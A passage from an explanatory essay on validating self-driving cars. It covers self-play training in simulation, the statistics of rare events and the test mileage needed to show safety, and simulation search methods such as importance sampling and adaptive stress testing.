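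More penalties would help, and Sisask and colleagues suggest one for driving through a junction while the light is red. They have not worked out how to penalise breaches of other rules. For example, they have not found a general method for a program to decide whether a car gave way.

### Gigaflow and 1.6 billion simulated kilometres

The closest thing to AlphaZero for driving came from Apple. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without any human driving data. The simulator, Gigaflow, covered that distance in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. The run cost under $8,000, or less than $5 per million kilometres.

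Gigaflow is this fast because it leaves out a lot. It has no camera images, only the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users, with some noise added. Its eight maps contain 136 kilometres of road, which the program stretches and flips for variety. Up to 150 road users share a map, and the same small network controls all of them, including cyclists and pedestrians.

Each road user earns points for reaching its destination and staying in lane, and loses points for collisions, red lights and harsh movements. The program varies these point values from one road user to the next. Most drive sensibly, some run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. No road user can tell what the others are rewarded for, so the policy has to cope with all of these behaviors.

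Most simulated driving is uneventful, like most real driving. Gigaflow therefore discards up to 80% of its experience, keeping the moments when an action turned out noticeably better or worse than expected.

The finished policy beat the best specialised planners on three public tests, none of which it had trained on. In nuPlan it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, all of which the researchers blamed on faulty starting positions, sensor noise or other road users. In a test built from Waymo's recordings it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and they judged that five were avoidable and the policy's fault. The researchers were assessing their own policy, and the other cars in both tests followed versions of the IDM, which makes bad driving less likely to cause a collision. Even so, these are very good results for a policy that had never learned from a human driver.

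The most quoted result is that the policy drove more than 3 million kilometres between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police. In the long test, however, every other road user was a copy of the policy, set to put safety first, and the researchers had reduced the noise. The result shows that the copies very rarely have incidents with each other, but not how the policy would perform among people.

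Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that they trained and tested their driving policy entirely in simulation and largely left out perception. They say their work can't support claims about real driving until someone transfers such a policy to a car.

Other groups have had mixed results with self-play. The policies trained for Tartu scored at most 30 on one test where Gigaflow's scored 93. This suggests that Gigaflow's result is not easy to reproduce, although the comparison isn't a fair replication because the Tartu networks were a tenth of the size and had far less training. High success rates can also hide frequent collisions. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) reports agents that reached 99.81% of their goals in unseen scenes, with a collision rate of 0.44%. The scenes last nine seconds, so that is about one collision every 34 minutes.

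### Half an hour of human driving

Copies of a policy that train together in self-play can settle on driving habits that no human shares. *SPACeR* (2025) names this as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. Cornelisse and colleagues point out that a policy rewarded only for arriving safely may learn to drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

To fix this, they trained a rough imitation of human drivers on a small amount of data, then penalised the self-play policy for straying too far from it. With 30 minutes of human driving, the share of scenes in which the policy caused a collision with replayed human traffic fell from 2.1% to 0.7%. With 30 hours, it was about the same, at 0.8%. A policy that imitated 52 days of driving caused such collisions in 1.6% of scenes. Departures from the road were slightly more common with human data: 0.6% with none, 1.4%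 with 30 minutes and 1.1% with 30 hours.

Half an hour of driving is surprisingly little, but it is probably enough to teach basic conventions, such as keeping right and leaving a gap, because they appear in almost every minute. A police officer waving cars through a red light may not appear at all in that time.

### Adding cameras

A policy that takes a list of exact positions as input can't drive a car without another system to supply them. Training a policy directly on simulated camera images is slow, because the simulator has to render every image and a large network has to process it. Zeng and Dong list unstable training and drift over long runs as problems with training inside a learned world model.

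Several groups therefore train driving and vision separately. Xiong and colleagues trained a policy by self-play over 2.4 billion kilometres, froze it, then trained a camera network on 1.83 million images to produce the same driving decisions. Rowe and colleagues used DAgger, with a self-play policy as the expert. They trained the student network on crude images that show cars as plain boxes, and later adapted it to real images. It scored 38.5 out of 100 in a photorealistic simulator, compared with 38.1 for the best policy trained on human driving.

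*DriveZero* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi, scored 46.6 on the same test. It also scored 95.3 on a test of short recorded scenes, where the human drivers scored 94.8. Its driving teacher normally practises among IDM cars and replayed pedestrians, but the version for real-world deployment also practises against copies of itself, which Xiaomi says respond more naturally. This self-play barely improved the nuPlan score, which Xiaomi attributes to nuPlan's cars following the IDM. If that is right, the standard test can't measure the improvement that matters most on real roads.

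Xiaomi's work therefore goes further than Gigaflow, but the team works on level 3 systems, which are supervised. A driverless service would be a much harder test.

### Racing drones and Gran Turismo

Policies trained in simulation have beaten champions at controlling fast vehicles. Sony's Gran Turismo Sophy, which Wurman, Barrett and colleagues described in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (2022), beat a team of four top players of the racing game in October 2021, after losing to the human team that July. Sophy practised in the same game it competed in, so its skills did not have to transfer from simulation to a real road. The hard part was teaching it etiquette, because racing has no exact rule for how much contact is fair, and the developers had to adjust the penalties for collisions.

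Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich, is a better comparison because it raced in the real world. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023), Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues report that it won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. They trained it in simulation, flew the real drone around the course, and measured where its motion and position estimates differed from the simulated ones. They then added those differences to the simulator and trained Swift further.

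| | Gran Turismo | Swift | Public roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between simulation and the real task | None | Measured on the same drone and course | Measurable for the car, much less so for other people |
| Course | Known tracks | Seven gates in known places | Changes with roadworks, weather and parked vehicles |
| Others present | Racers with the same aim | One rival, which the policy could not detect | Anyone, with any aim |
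| Score | Race position, with penalties for contact | Time to pass the gates | Safety, progress, law and courtesy together |

Swift's record also shows that winning is very different from being safe. Swift was the best racer there, but it crashed in 8 of 25 races, losing four by hitting its opponent and four by hitting a gate.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite Swift as an example of how to move a policy out of simulation, and one of them, Vladlen Koltun, worked on both projects. A car developer could use Swift's method to correct its simulation of brakes, tyres and steering. Swift's team needed only a little flight data because the same drone would fly the same course again. But to correct simulated drivers in the same way, a developer would have to measure how people respond to the new policy, which requires running it on the road among them.

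## The arithmetic of rare events

Developers also have to drive on real roads to find the situations that nobody thought to simulate, and the rarer those situations are, the more miles it takes.

### Ten thousand kinds of situation

Suppose that road situations come in *N* types, and that a car meets type *i* on average *λᵢ* times per mile. In a long tail, each *λᵢ* is tiny but their sum is not. If the encounters happen at random, the chance that a car has still not met type *i* after *n* miles is *e*<sup>−*λᵢn*</sup>. The car therefore meets types that are new to it at a rate of

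$$U(n)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i e^{-\lambda_i n}$$

As an invented example, take 10,000 types in four groups:

| Types in the group | How often each type occurs | Encounters with the whole group, per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Once in 1 million miles | 10 |
| 100 | Once in 10 million miles | 10 |
| 1,000 | Once in 100 million miles | 10 |
| 8,890 | Once in 1 billion miles | 8.9 |

The rarest group accounts for nearly as many encounters as the most common one because it contains so many types. Suppose that engineers fix the software perfectly after the first encounter with each type, and that one first encounter in 1,000 kills somebody.

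| Miles driven | Types not yet met | Share of encounters that are with new types | Deaths from new types, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 9,743 | 55% | 2.2 |
| 100 million | 8,412 | 30% | 1.2 |
| 300 million | 6,636 | 18% | 0.7 |
| 1 billion | 3,270 | 8% | 0.3 |

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In this example, a car with 100 million miles of experience would still kill people about that often in new situations alone. To have a 95% chance of meeting all 10,000 types, it would have to drive about 12 billion miles, which would take nearly 40 years at Waymo's current 6 million miles a week.

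The number 10,000 is arbitrary, and may well be too low. Phil Koopman points out in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that a situation can be new even if everything in it is familiar. A car should stop at a stop sign on a fixed pole and then go, even if someone is resting a hand on the pole. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Forty ordinary features can form 9,880 combinations of three.

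Koopman, an engineer who has worked on driverless car safety for about 30 years, doubts that developers can collect enough of these cases. He argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that if the tail is heavy enough, a company that fixes failures as it finds them on the road may never reach acceptable safety. Adding a fifth group to the example shows why. If 100,000 further types each occur once in 10 billion miles, they add another death per 100 million miles, and a billion miles of driving removes only a tenth of that added risk.

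The example is too pessimistic in assuming that a car learns nothing about a situation until it has met it. A car that slows down for anything unfamiliar will survive many first encounters, and one good fix may cover hundreds of types. The example is also too optimistic, because fixes can fail and experience of ordinary driving may carry over poorly to rare situations. In the work zones that Ghosh and colleagues rebuilt, the best planner trained on ordinary driving, a hybrid of rules and a neural network, scored only 57.5 out of 100, and every planner failed to make lane changes that the temporary layouts required.

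### Estimating what nobody has met

A real developer doesn't know the rates in such a table, but can still estimate how much of the tail is missing. The method comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts, faced a similar problem when breaking German Enigma ciphers. Their estimate of the chance that the next observation will be of a new type is

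$$\hat{U}=\frac{\text{number of types seen exactly once}}{\text{number of observations}}$$

After 100 million miles, the car in the example has had about 3,889 encounters and has met about 1,172 types exactly once. Dividing 1,172 by 3,889 gives 30%, which matches the share in the table. The estimate works because types seen once are about as rare as many of the types not yet seen. If almost every type in a log appears dozens of times, probably few types are missing.

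The missing share also tends to stay close to its average. A bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) implies that, with 3,889 observations, the chance that the share is more than three percentage points above its average is at most 3%. This assumes that the observations are independent and that the world does not change. A fleet that moves from Phoenix to a snowy city breaks the second assumption, so its old estimate is of little use for the new roads.

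A single encounter may also not be enough to learn from. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to conditions that a system has met too few times to handle reliably. If the car in the example needed five encounters with a type to handle it reliably, 44% of its encounters after 300 million miles would still be with types it had met too few times, compared with 18% if one encounter were enough.

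Someone must also decide what counts as a type. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to sort recorded motorway scenes into categories. They then added an imaginary category with a chosen frequency and calculated how many scenes a dataset would need for a given confidence that it contained every category, including the imaginary one. Finer categories describe traffic better but require more data. A developer could therefore make a dataset look complete by using coarse categories, such as "pedestrian near a stop sign", which would group the construction worker with the person leaning on the pole.

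*Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020) describes a simpler version, borrowed from software engineering, that tracks how often surprises occur. If surprises are rare now, they will probably stay rare in the near future, provided that engineers are really looking for them. Neither method measures how severe the surprises are. A car that meets one new situation per million miles could be very safe if the situations are odd-looking trailers, but not if they are children running into the road.

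### Miles without a death

A developer can also ignore the types and count failures. Suppose a car has a failure rate of *F* per mile. It drives *n* miles without a failure with probability (1 − *F*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is very close to *e*<sup>−*Fn*</sup> when *F* is small. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below *F*, the developer needs enough miles that a car with a rate of *F* would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

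$$e^{-Fn}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n=\frac{-\ln(0.05)}{F}\approx\frac{3}{F}$$

For 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, this gives 275 million miles. One death along the way raises the requirement to about 435 million.

Shorter records are very weak evidence of safety. Koopman (2023) notes that, at the average human rate, a test of 10 million miles should involve no deaths. A car three times as dangerous would still have a 72% chance of finishing that test without killing anybody.

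A clean record over 275 million miles would show only that the car was no worse than the average for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the RAND Corporation, also worked out the distance needed to show that it was better. If *λ*₀ is the human rate and *λ*₁ the car's true rate, the distance is

$$n=\lambda_1\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta}}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2$$

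The two *z* values, 1.645 and 0.842, set the acceptable risks of error at 5% for declaring an equally dangerous car safer and 20% for missing a real improvement. For a car that is 20% safer than people, the required test distance is 11 billion miles. Over that distance, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the car about 99. A smaller gap would be hard to distinguish from chance.

| What the developer wants to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
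|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| No worse than people, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than people | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The required distance grows quickly as the improvement shrinks. A car that is 5% safer would need 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock add that the human rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and that treating it as uncertain would raise every mileage figure.

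They concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety", because a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. The assumed fleet size is now badly out of date. Derek Jones, a software engineering researcher, objected on a mailing list in December 2025 that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day could cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Strigini, 2025) replies that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to approve a car before mass use, when no such fleet exists.

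Both points seem right. Waymo now covers 275 million miles in less than 11 months, so the smallest target for deaths is within reach, and the targets for injuries and crashes are easy to reach. This comparison covers only mileage, not whether Waymo's actual crash rates meet the targets. But Waymo built up that mileage by carrying passengers, and at its present pace 11 billion miles would still take about 36 years.

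### When the software changes

The calculation assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same throughout. Strigini, who studies software reliability, says this is normally wrong. Developers change their software because they have found something to fix, and a change that makes the car better at left turns could make it worse at noticing cyclists.

If a company replaces its software every six weeks and drives 6 million miles a week, each version covers 36 million miles. With no deaths in that distance, the company can be 95% confident only that the version causes fewer than 8.3 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly eight times the human rate. Miles driven by earlier versions should also count, since most of the software usually stays the same between releases. They should count for less than the current version's miles because some of the software has changed, but no simple formula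 gives the right discount.

Strigini prefers to ask how much a driving record should change an engineer's existing beliefs. Suppose the engineer thinks a new version causes either 0.5 or 5 deaths per 100 million miles, and it then drives 36 million miles without a death. That record is about five times as likely if the lower rate is correct.

| Her confidence beforehand that the car is the safer kind | Afterwards |
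|---|---|
| 10% | 36% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 98% |

The three engineers draw very different conclusions from the same miles. Strigini and his colleague Bev Littlewood argued in 1993 that this is a serious problem for airliners, where claims of one accident per billion flying hours rest almost entirely on evidence from before the test flights. For driverless cars, much of the earlier evidence comes from simulation. It can therefore reduce the road miles needed, but only to the extent that the engineer has reason to trust the simulator on rare events.

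### The curse of rarity

Rarity also makes it harder for a policy to learn. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, Liu and Feng (2024) argue that safety-critical events are so rare, in an environment with so many variables, that most driving data contains almost no information about them. They consider this a more important problem than the shape of the tail.

A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of *n* samples, works out how each one would adjust the network's parameters, and averages the adjustments. Liu and Feng compare two averages:

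$$\tilde{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i \qquad\qquad \hat{\mu}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}Y_i\,\mathbb{1}_B(X_i)$$

*Yᵢ* is the adjustment from sample *Xᵢ*, and the symbol 𝟙<sub>*B*</sub> equals 1 for a safety-critical sample and 0 for any other. The average on the left uses everything, while the one on the right ignores ordinary driving. If the adjustments from ordinary driving cancel out in the long run, both averages point in the same direction. But in any one batch the ordinary samples add noise, and Liu and Feng prove that

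$$\text{Var}(\tilde{\mu})\ \ge\ 10^{\,r}\,\text{Var}(\hat{\mu})$$

where *r* is the rarity of critical events, so that *r* is 6 if they make up one sample in a million. The variance is then at least a million times larger, and the typical error at least a thousand times. In practice, 99% of batches of 10,000 samples would not contain a single critical event. AlphaZero had no such trouble, because every game it played ended in a result it could learn from.

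The problem gets worse as a driving policy improves, because a safer policy produces fewer failures to learn from. Standard methods for unbalanced data don't help enough. Liu and Feng say these methods can cope when common cases outnumber rare ones by up to about 1,000 to one, but that the ratio in driving often exceeds a million to one.

The proof assumes that critical samples produce adjustments of about the same size as ordinary ones. Liu and Feng say this is roughly true at the start of training, when the network's parameters are random. Later, a network that already drives well on an empty road probably gets only small adjustments from more empty road, so the noise should be less than the formula gives. The factor of a million therefore applies best to the start of training.

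The obvious remedy is to train mostly on critical events, as Gigaflow partly did, though choosing those events is difficult. An earlier version of the argument, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), warns that crashes alone are not enough, because the policy must also learn from near misses it handled correctly. Other methods make rare events frequent in simulation. Liu and Feng also hope for models that need fewer examples, and note that people learn to drive in under 100 hours.

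### Ten nines or eleven

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A system that succeeds 99% of the time has two nines, one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three, and each further nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Alyssa Vance used this count in *Humans are very reliable agents* to explain why driverless cars were late while AI was improving quickly at language and images. American roads have about one death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is about one fatal error in 10 billion decisions.

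Vance gives this as about 99.999999999%, which has one nine too many. One failure in 10 billion is 99.99999999%, or ten nines, while the printed figure means one in 100 billion. The mistake does not affect Vance's argument that people are around 100,000 times as reliable as a very good deep learning model. Vance's example of such a model got 99.997% of its outputs right, which is about one error in 33,000.

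The assumption of 100 decisions per mile matters more. With 1,000 per mile, the printed percentage would be correct, and with ten, drivers would have only nine nines of reliability. Nobody can count a driver's decisions, so reliability per decision, unlike deaths per mile, has no definite value.

A reader of Vance's essay raised a stronger objection, that drivers make many more than 100 decisions per mile and can correct most wrong ones with another decision. Suppose a driver makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 decisions, or every 100 miles. She fails to notice it in time once in 100 such cases, the other driver fails to make room once in 100, and the road and the car fail to protect everyone once in 100. Multiplying these rates gives one death in 10 billion decisions, even though no single step is more than 99.99% reliable.

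The multiplication assumes that the failures are independent, and they often aren't. A drunk driver makes more mistakes and notices fewer of them. Still, the objection largely undermines the comparison with an image classifier, which gets one attempt at each picture. A driverless car that misreads a pedestrian in one camera frame gets another frame a fraction of a second later. Another reader pointed out that some of the nines are due to the engineers who designed the roads and vehicles, and a driverless car benefits from most of their work too.

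Vance is right that average performance on a benchmark is a poor guide to safety on the road. But developers don't need a neural network that is right 9,999,999,999 times out of 10 billion, because the ten nines describe traffic as a whole, including the chances to recover from a mistake.

### The march of nines

Vance also wrote that each additional nine typically takes as much engineering effort as the last. Karpathy, formerly of Tesla, makes the same claim in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He recalls a demonstration in about 2014 in which a Waymo car drove him around Palo Alto perfectly, which made him think driverless cars were very close. He says a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and "every single nine is the same amount of work".

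The long-tail example gives one way to test this. The first nine, which cuts the rate of encounters with new types to a tenth of its starting value, takes about 830 million miles of driving. The second and third nines take another 2.3 billion miles each. By then almost all the remaining types are equally rare, and for equally rare types Karpathy's rule is exactly right if "work" means miles. If the tail continues into ever rarer types, however, each nine takes more miles than the one before.

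Each additional nine of reliability takes ten times as many miles to prove. By the zero-failure rule, showing that a car fails less than once in a million miles takes 3 million miles without a failure. Showing less than one failure in 10 million miles takes 30 million, and one in 100 million takes 300 million. Liu and Feng expect development costs to rise as the remaining events get rarer, though they illustrate this with a sketched curve, not cost data.

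Karpathy could reply that he means engineers' time, and that a growing fleet accumulates miles faster. Waymo's total road mileage grew about thirtyfold between October 2018 and October 2026, enough to demonstrate roughly one and a half further nines. Better tools or more general models might even make later nines easier to reach. Patel suggested in the interview that newer AI models supply some of the common sense that developers once had to build, such as understanding a person waving cars down a road. Karpathy was not convinced that developers get this without extra work.

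He offers little evidence that every nine takes equal work. Asked why self-driving took so long, he estimated that Tesla had gone through "maybe three nines or two nines" in his five years there, and added that he didn't know. That is an average of 20 to 30 months per nine. To show that the work is equal, he would need a separate figure for each nine and a fixed measure of failure, and he gives neither. Because the march of nines is an experienced engineer's impression, it is a poor basis for predicting when the next nine will arrive, though it is still a good reason to distrust a perfect demonstration.

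## Searching simulation for dangerous scenarios

In a simulator, engineers can make rare events happen much more often than on real roads, then correct for the higher frequency in their calculations. They can also use a program to search for situations in which the car fails.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a driver on the cross street runs a red light in one of every million junction crossings. The policy crashes in 20% of those cases and never crashes at junctions otherwise, so its true rate is one crash in 5 million crossings. A simulator that copied real traffic would need 5 million runs, on average, to produce one crash.

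With importance sampling, engineers simulate the dangerous behaviour more often than it really occurs, then weight each result by its real probability divided by its sampled probability:

$$\hat{P}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Here *xᵢ* is everything that varies in run *i*, *p* is its probability in real traffic, and *q* is its probability in the simulator. *I* is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't.

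Engineers might make the other driver run the light in half of 1,000 simulated crossings. The policy then crashes about 100 times. Each crash is weighted by the real probability of the driver running the light divided by the simulated probability, which is 0.000001/0.5, or 0.000002. The estimated crash probability is therefore 100 × 0.000002/1,000, or one in 5 million crossings. With 90% confidence, this estimate is within about 16% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about 560 million runs to be as precise.

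The weights contain the real-world probability, so any error in it carries over to the estimate. If drivers actually run that light five times in a million, the true rate is one crash in a million crossings, but the 1,000 runs would look the same and the estimate would still be one in 5 million. More runs would make the engineers more confident in that estimate without correcting it.

Complicated scenes cause a different problem, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of every random choice in it. If 100 weights each lie between 0.9 and 1.1, their product can range from about 0.00003 to 14,000, so a few heavily weighted runs can dominate the average. Liu and Feng say that importance sampling can become severely inefficient for this kind of reason, and that many existing methods handle only short scenes with few road users.

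### Adaptive stress testing

Engineers may also want to know how the car is most likely to fail. In adaptive stress testing, a program controls the car's surroundings and searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Engineers first used this method on aircraft collision-avoidance systems, and later on cars and electric ferries, according to *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026).

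Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, tried it on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph. At each step, the search chose how the pedestrians accelerated and how much error to add to the car's sensor readings. Its reward was

$$R=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the car hits a pedestrian}\\ -10{,}000-1{,}000\,d & \text{if time runs out without a collision}\\ -\log(1+M) & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

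where *d* is the final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian, and *M* measures how unusual the chosen actions are. The large penalty pushes the search towards a collision, and the small ones push it towards the most ordinary collision it can find.

The search is in effect a game against the car, and like AlphaZero's games, it can be restarted exactly and scored automatically. One version used Monte Carlo tree search, the kind of search AlphaZero used. Another used reinforcement learning with a neural network. It found collisions that were more likely to happen and needed between 2 and 1,600 times fewer simulated steps than the first.

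The car followed a version of the IDM adapted to stop for pedestrians only once they were in the road. In one scenario, the search found that a pedestrian could walk off the kerb almost normally and be hit, at a total penalty of only 1.7. This was a real fault, and the obvious remedy was to make the car look beyond the kerb. In the other two scenarios, the penalties were 62 and 52, and a pedestrian had turned towards the car. Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian and said that such collisions give a designer no information about how to improve the car.

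In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) changed the reward so that a collision counted only if the car had behaved improperly. They judged this with a set of rules that use the road users' speeds and braking ability to calculate a safe distance, and specify how each must respond when the gap is too small. The car was not at fault in most of the collisions found with the original reward, but was at fault in all of those found with the new one. In most of the latter, it had behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the run.

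In a scene with two cars and two pedestrians, the original search also kept finding cases in which the leading car stopped well before the crossing and a pedestrian then walked up to it. Corso and colleagues therefore added a reward for collisions that differed from those already found.

### Dense reinforcement learning

A search for likely failures doesn't give a crash rate. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, combined such a search with crash-rate estimation. They trained simulated traffic to make dangerous maneuvers around the car, and kept track of the weights needed to correct for how rare those maneuvers are in normal driving.

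In one simulator, the other vehicles normally drive as people do in recordings. At selected moments, a neural network makes one of them attempt something dangerous, such as cutting in, with a learned probability. At all other moments the behaviour keeps its natural probability, so its weight is 1, which should keep the product of the weights from becoming extremely large or small.

The curse of rarity made this network hard to train, since almost every moment of driving is uninformative. The researchers therefore estimated the chance of a crash within about a second, deleted the moments without a meaningful risk, and joined up the rest, which is the "dense" part of the method. In a simpler test, where the network was trained only to cause crashes, they deleted 99.3% of the time steps. The network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause more crashes, while one trained on all of them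 made no progress.

The table gives the number of runs needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
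| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

Feng and colleagues claim a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times. The lower end has better support. On the 400-metre highway, they ran 234 million tests in ordinary simulated traffic, where the car crashed about once in 6.3 million runs. In the trained traffic, it crashed once in 312 runs. After weighting, the crash rates, types and severity agreed within the precision of the test, which was limited because the ordinary runs contained only about 37 crashes.

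The largest speed-ups come from the test tracks, where a real Lincoln saloon running open-source driving software drove among simulated vehicles. The figure of 25 million ordinary runs must come from a calculation or a simulation, because nobody could have driven that many on a track. Estimates from 117 weighted runs can also look more precise than they are if a rare, heavily weighted kind of crash has not yet occurred.

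### Searches guided by language models

Recent searches use language models to propose scenarios. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPHINX* that earlier searches of this kind relied too much on a model's general ideas about dangerous traffic, or only on whether the car crashed. Two crashes can have quite different causes, such as the car noticing another vehicle late or noticing it but hesitating.

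SPHINX, published in June 2026, first diagnoses a driving policy's weaknesses. It runs the policy in a simulator and records which parts of the camera image most affect its decisions, how uncertain those decisions are, and how abruptly the steering and braking change. A model that handles text and images examines the worst moments and writes an explanation of what went wrong. A language model then plans new scenes that target that weakness, a program builds them in the simulator, and the policy trains on them.

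The researchers compared SPHINX with two earlier methods, ChatScene and LLM-Attacker, on five kinds of scene, including sudden cut-ins, vehicles pulling out and wrong-way drivers. The figures are the average share of scenes that each policy completed without an infraction.

| Policy | Before retraining | ChatScene | LLM-Attacker | SPHINX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2, a simple network from 2016 | 22% | 42% | 58% | 86% |
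| TransFuser | 31% | 50% | 65% | 88% |
| TCP | 37% | 54% | 70% | 93% |
| RAP-ResNet | 31% | 53% | 68% | 92% |

In one wrong-way case, the original policy kept accelerating gently towards the oncoming vehicle and braked fully only in the last frame examined. After retraining, it came off the accelerator and braked early, at about 40% of full force.

These are large gains, but the test somewhat favours SPHINX. The researchers built the test set by pooling critical scenes from all three methods, so it includes SPHINX's own kind of scene, and they don't say whether they kept the test scenes out of training. They also report no results for ordinary driving, where a policy trained on many emergencies might brake too readily. All the tests took place in simulation, and a 93% success rate still means a failure in about one scene out of 14.

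### Missing variables, unfair crashes and wrong frequencies

A search covers only what its designers allow to vary. Koren and colleagues varied pedestrians' movements and sensor errors. Feng and colleagues described driving scenarios with a standard six-layer scheme but mainly varied two layers, road geometry and moving objects, and left weather for later work. No search over vehicle movements would have found the traffic-cone trick from San Francisco. Language models widen the range because they can propose anything they can describe, but SPHINX still has to reject any scene that needs an object its simulator lacks.

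A search may find crashes that are practically impossible. In the test where Feng and colleagues rewarded the network only for crashes, three vehicles boxed the car in together, with one cutting in ahead, another changing lanes behind, and a third accelerating. Real drivers almost never coordinate like this. Importance sampling would give such a crash a tiny weight, but a plain search can report it alongside much more likely ones.

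Other failures may be unavoidable, and it is hard to write a rule that removes only those. SPHINX requires the surrounding traffic to obey the law, so that any failure is the policy's fault. Do and colleagues say this rule excludes, for example, a vehicle driving the wrong way into oncoming traffic, yet wrong-way drivers are one of their five test categories. Including them is sensible because people do drive the wrong way and a good policy can sometimes avoid hitting them, but it means the rule as written is too strict.

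Failures found for one policy may also be poor predictors of failures in the next. Sun and colleagues compared the scenes in which five planners scored zero on a common simulation benchmark, and found that these sets of scenes overlapped by only 17% to 44%. They take this as a sign that the benchmark's scoring is unreliable. Feng and colleagues, however, trained traffic against one policy and used it, without retraining, to test a second policy about 1,000 times faster than with ordinary traffic. A developer would still be wise to search again after each major software change.

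The accuracy of a crash rate estimated from a search is limited by the accuracy of its traffic model. Huang, Arief and colleagues (2019) measured part of this problem in *Evaluation Uncertainty in Data-Driven Self-Driving Testing*, using 12,304 recorded lane changes at about 30 metres per second. They fitted curves to the gaps and closing speeds, then used importance sampling to estimate how often a test car would crash when another vehicle cut in. The fitted curves were slightly uncertain because the recordings were only a sample of real lane changes. Allowing for this uncertainty raised the upper limit on the crash rate by about half. More simulations did not reduce the uncertainty because they added no new recordings.

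Huang and colleagues also estimated the chance of an event in a simpler problem, where the answer was known to be about three in 10 million. They calculated standard 95% confidence intervals, which counted only the randomness of the simulation. These intervals contained the right answer 2% of the time when the model was fitted to 100 observations, and 19% of the time with 10,000. Even these results assume that the fitted curve has the right shape. The error could be larger if distracted drivers cut in differently from everyone else and the curve does not account for them.

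Feng and colleagues call their results unbiased, but by this they mean that the trained traffic produces the same average result as their ordinary simulated traffic. They built the ordinary traffic from recordings of human driving and argue that it therefore represents real roads. If the recordings contain too few reckless drivers, both kinds of traffic will produce the same wrong result.

Getting the frequency of a situation wrong matters much less when the aim is to find faults. The car that ignored pedestrians until they left the kerb needed fixing regardless of how often people step out. Searches are therefore probably more useful for improving a policy than for proving it is safe.

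### Checking simulators against tracks and roads

A developer can check a simulator by running the same test in simulation and on a closed track. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues did this at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. They scanned part of the site with lidar and cameras to build a detailed virtual copy. In their scenario, a car turned right while a pedestrian started to cross, hesitated and went on. Their search varied when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they paused.

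The researchers then repeated selected cases on the track with a real car and a pedestrian dummy. Of the cases that were unsafe in simulation, 62.5% were also unsafe on the track, and the car hit the dummy in at least one of them. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3% were also safe on the track.

These results are encouraging for a tool that picks out cases worth testing, since most of its warnings were real. They are less reassuring for a developer who wants to skip track tests, because about one in 15 cases that looked safe in simulation was unsafe on the track. The percentages could come from as few as 8 warnings, 5 of them correct, and 15 cases judged safe, 14 of them correctly. If so, the true share of correct warnings could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. Fremont and colleagues also found that repeating the same simulated test could give different results, because the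 driving software did not always behave the same way.

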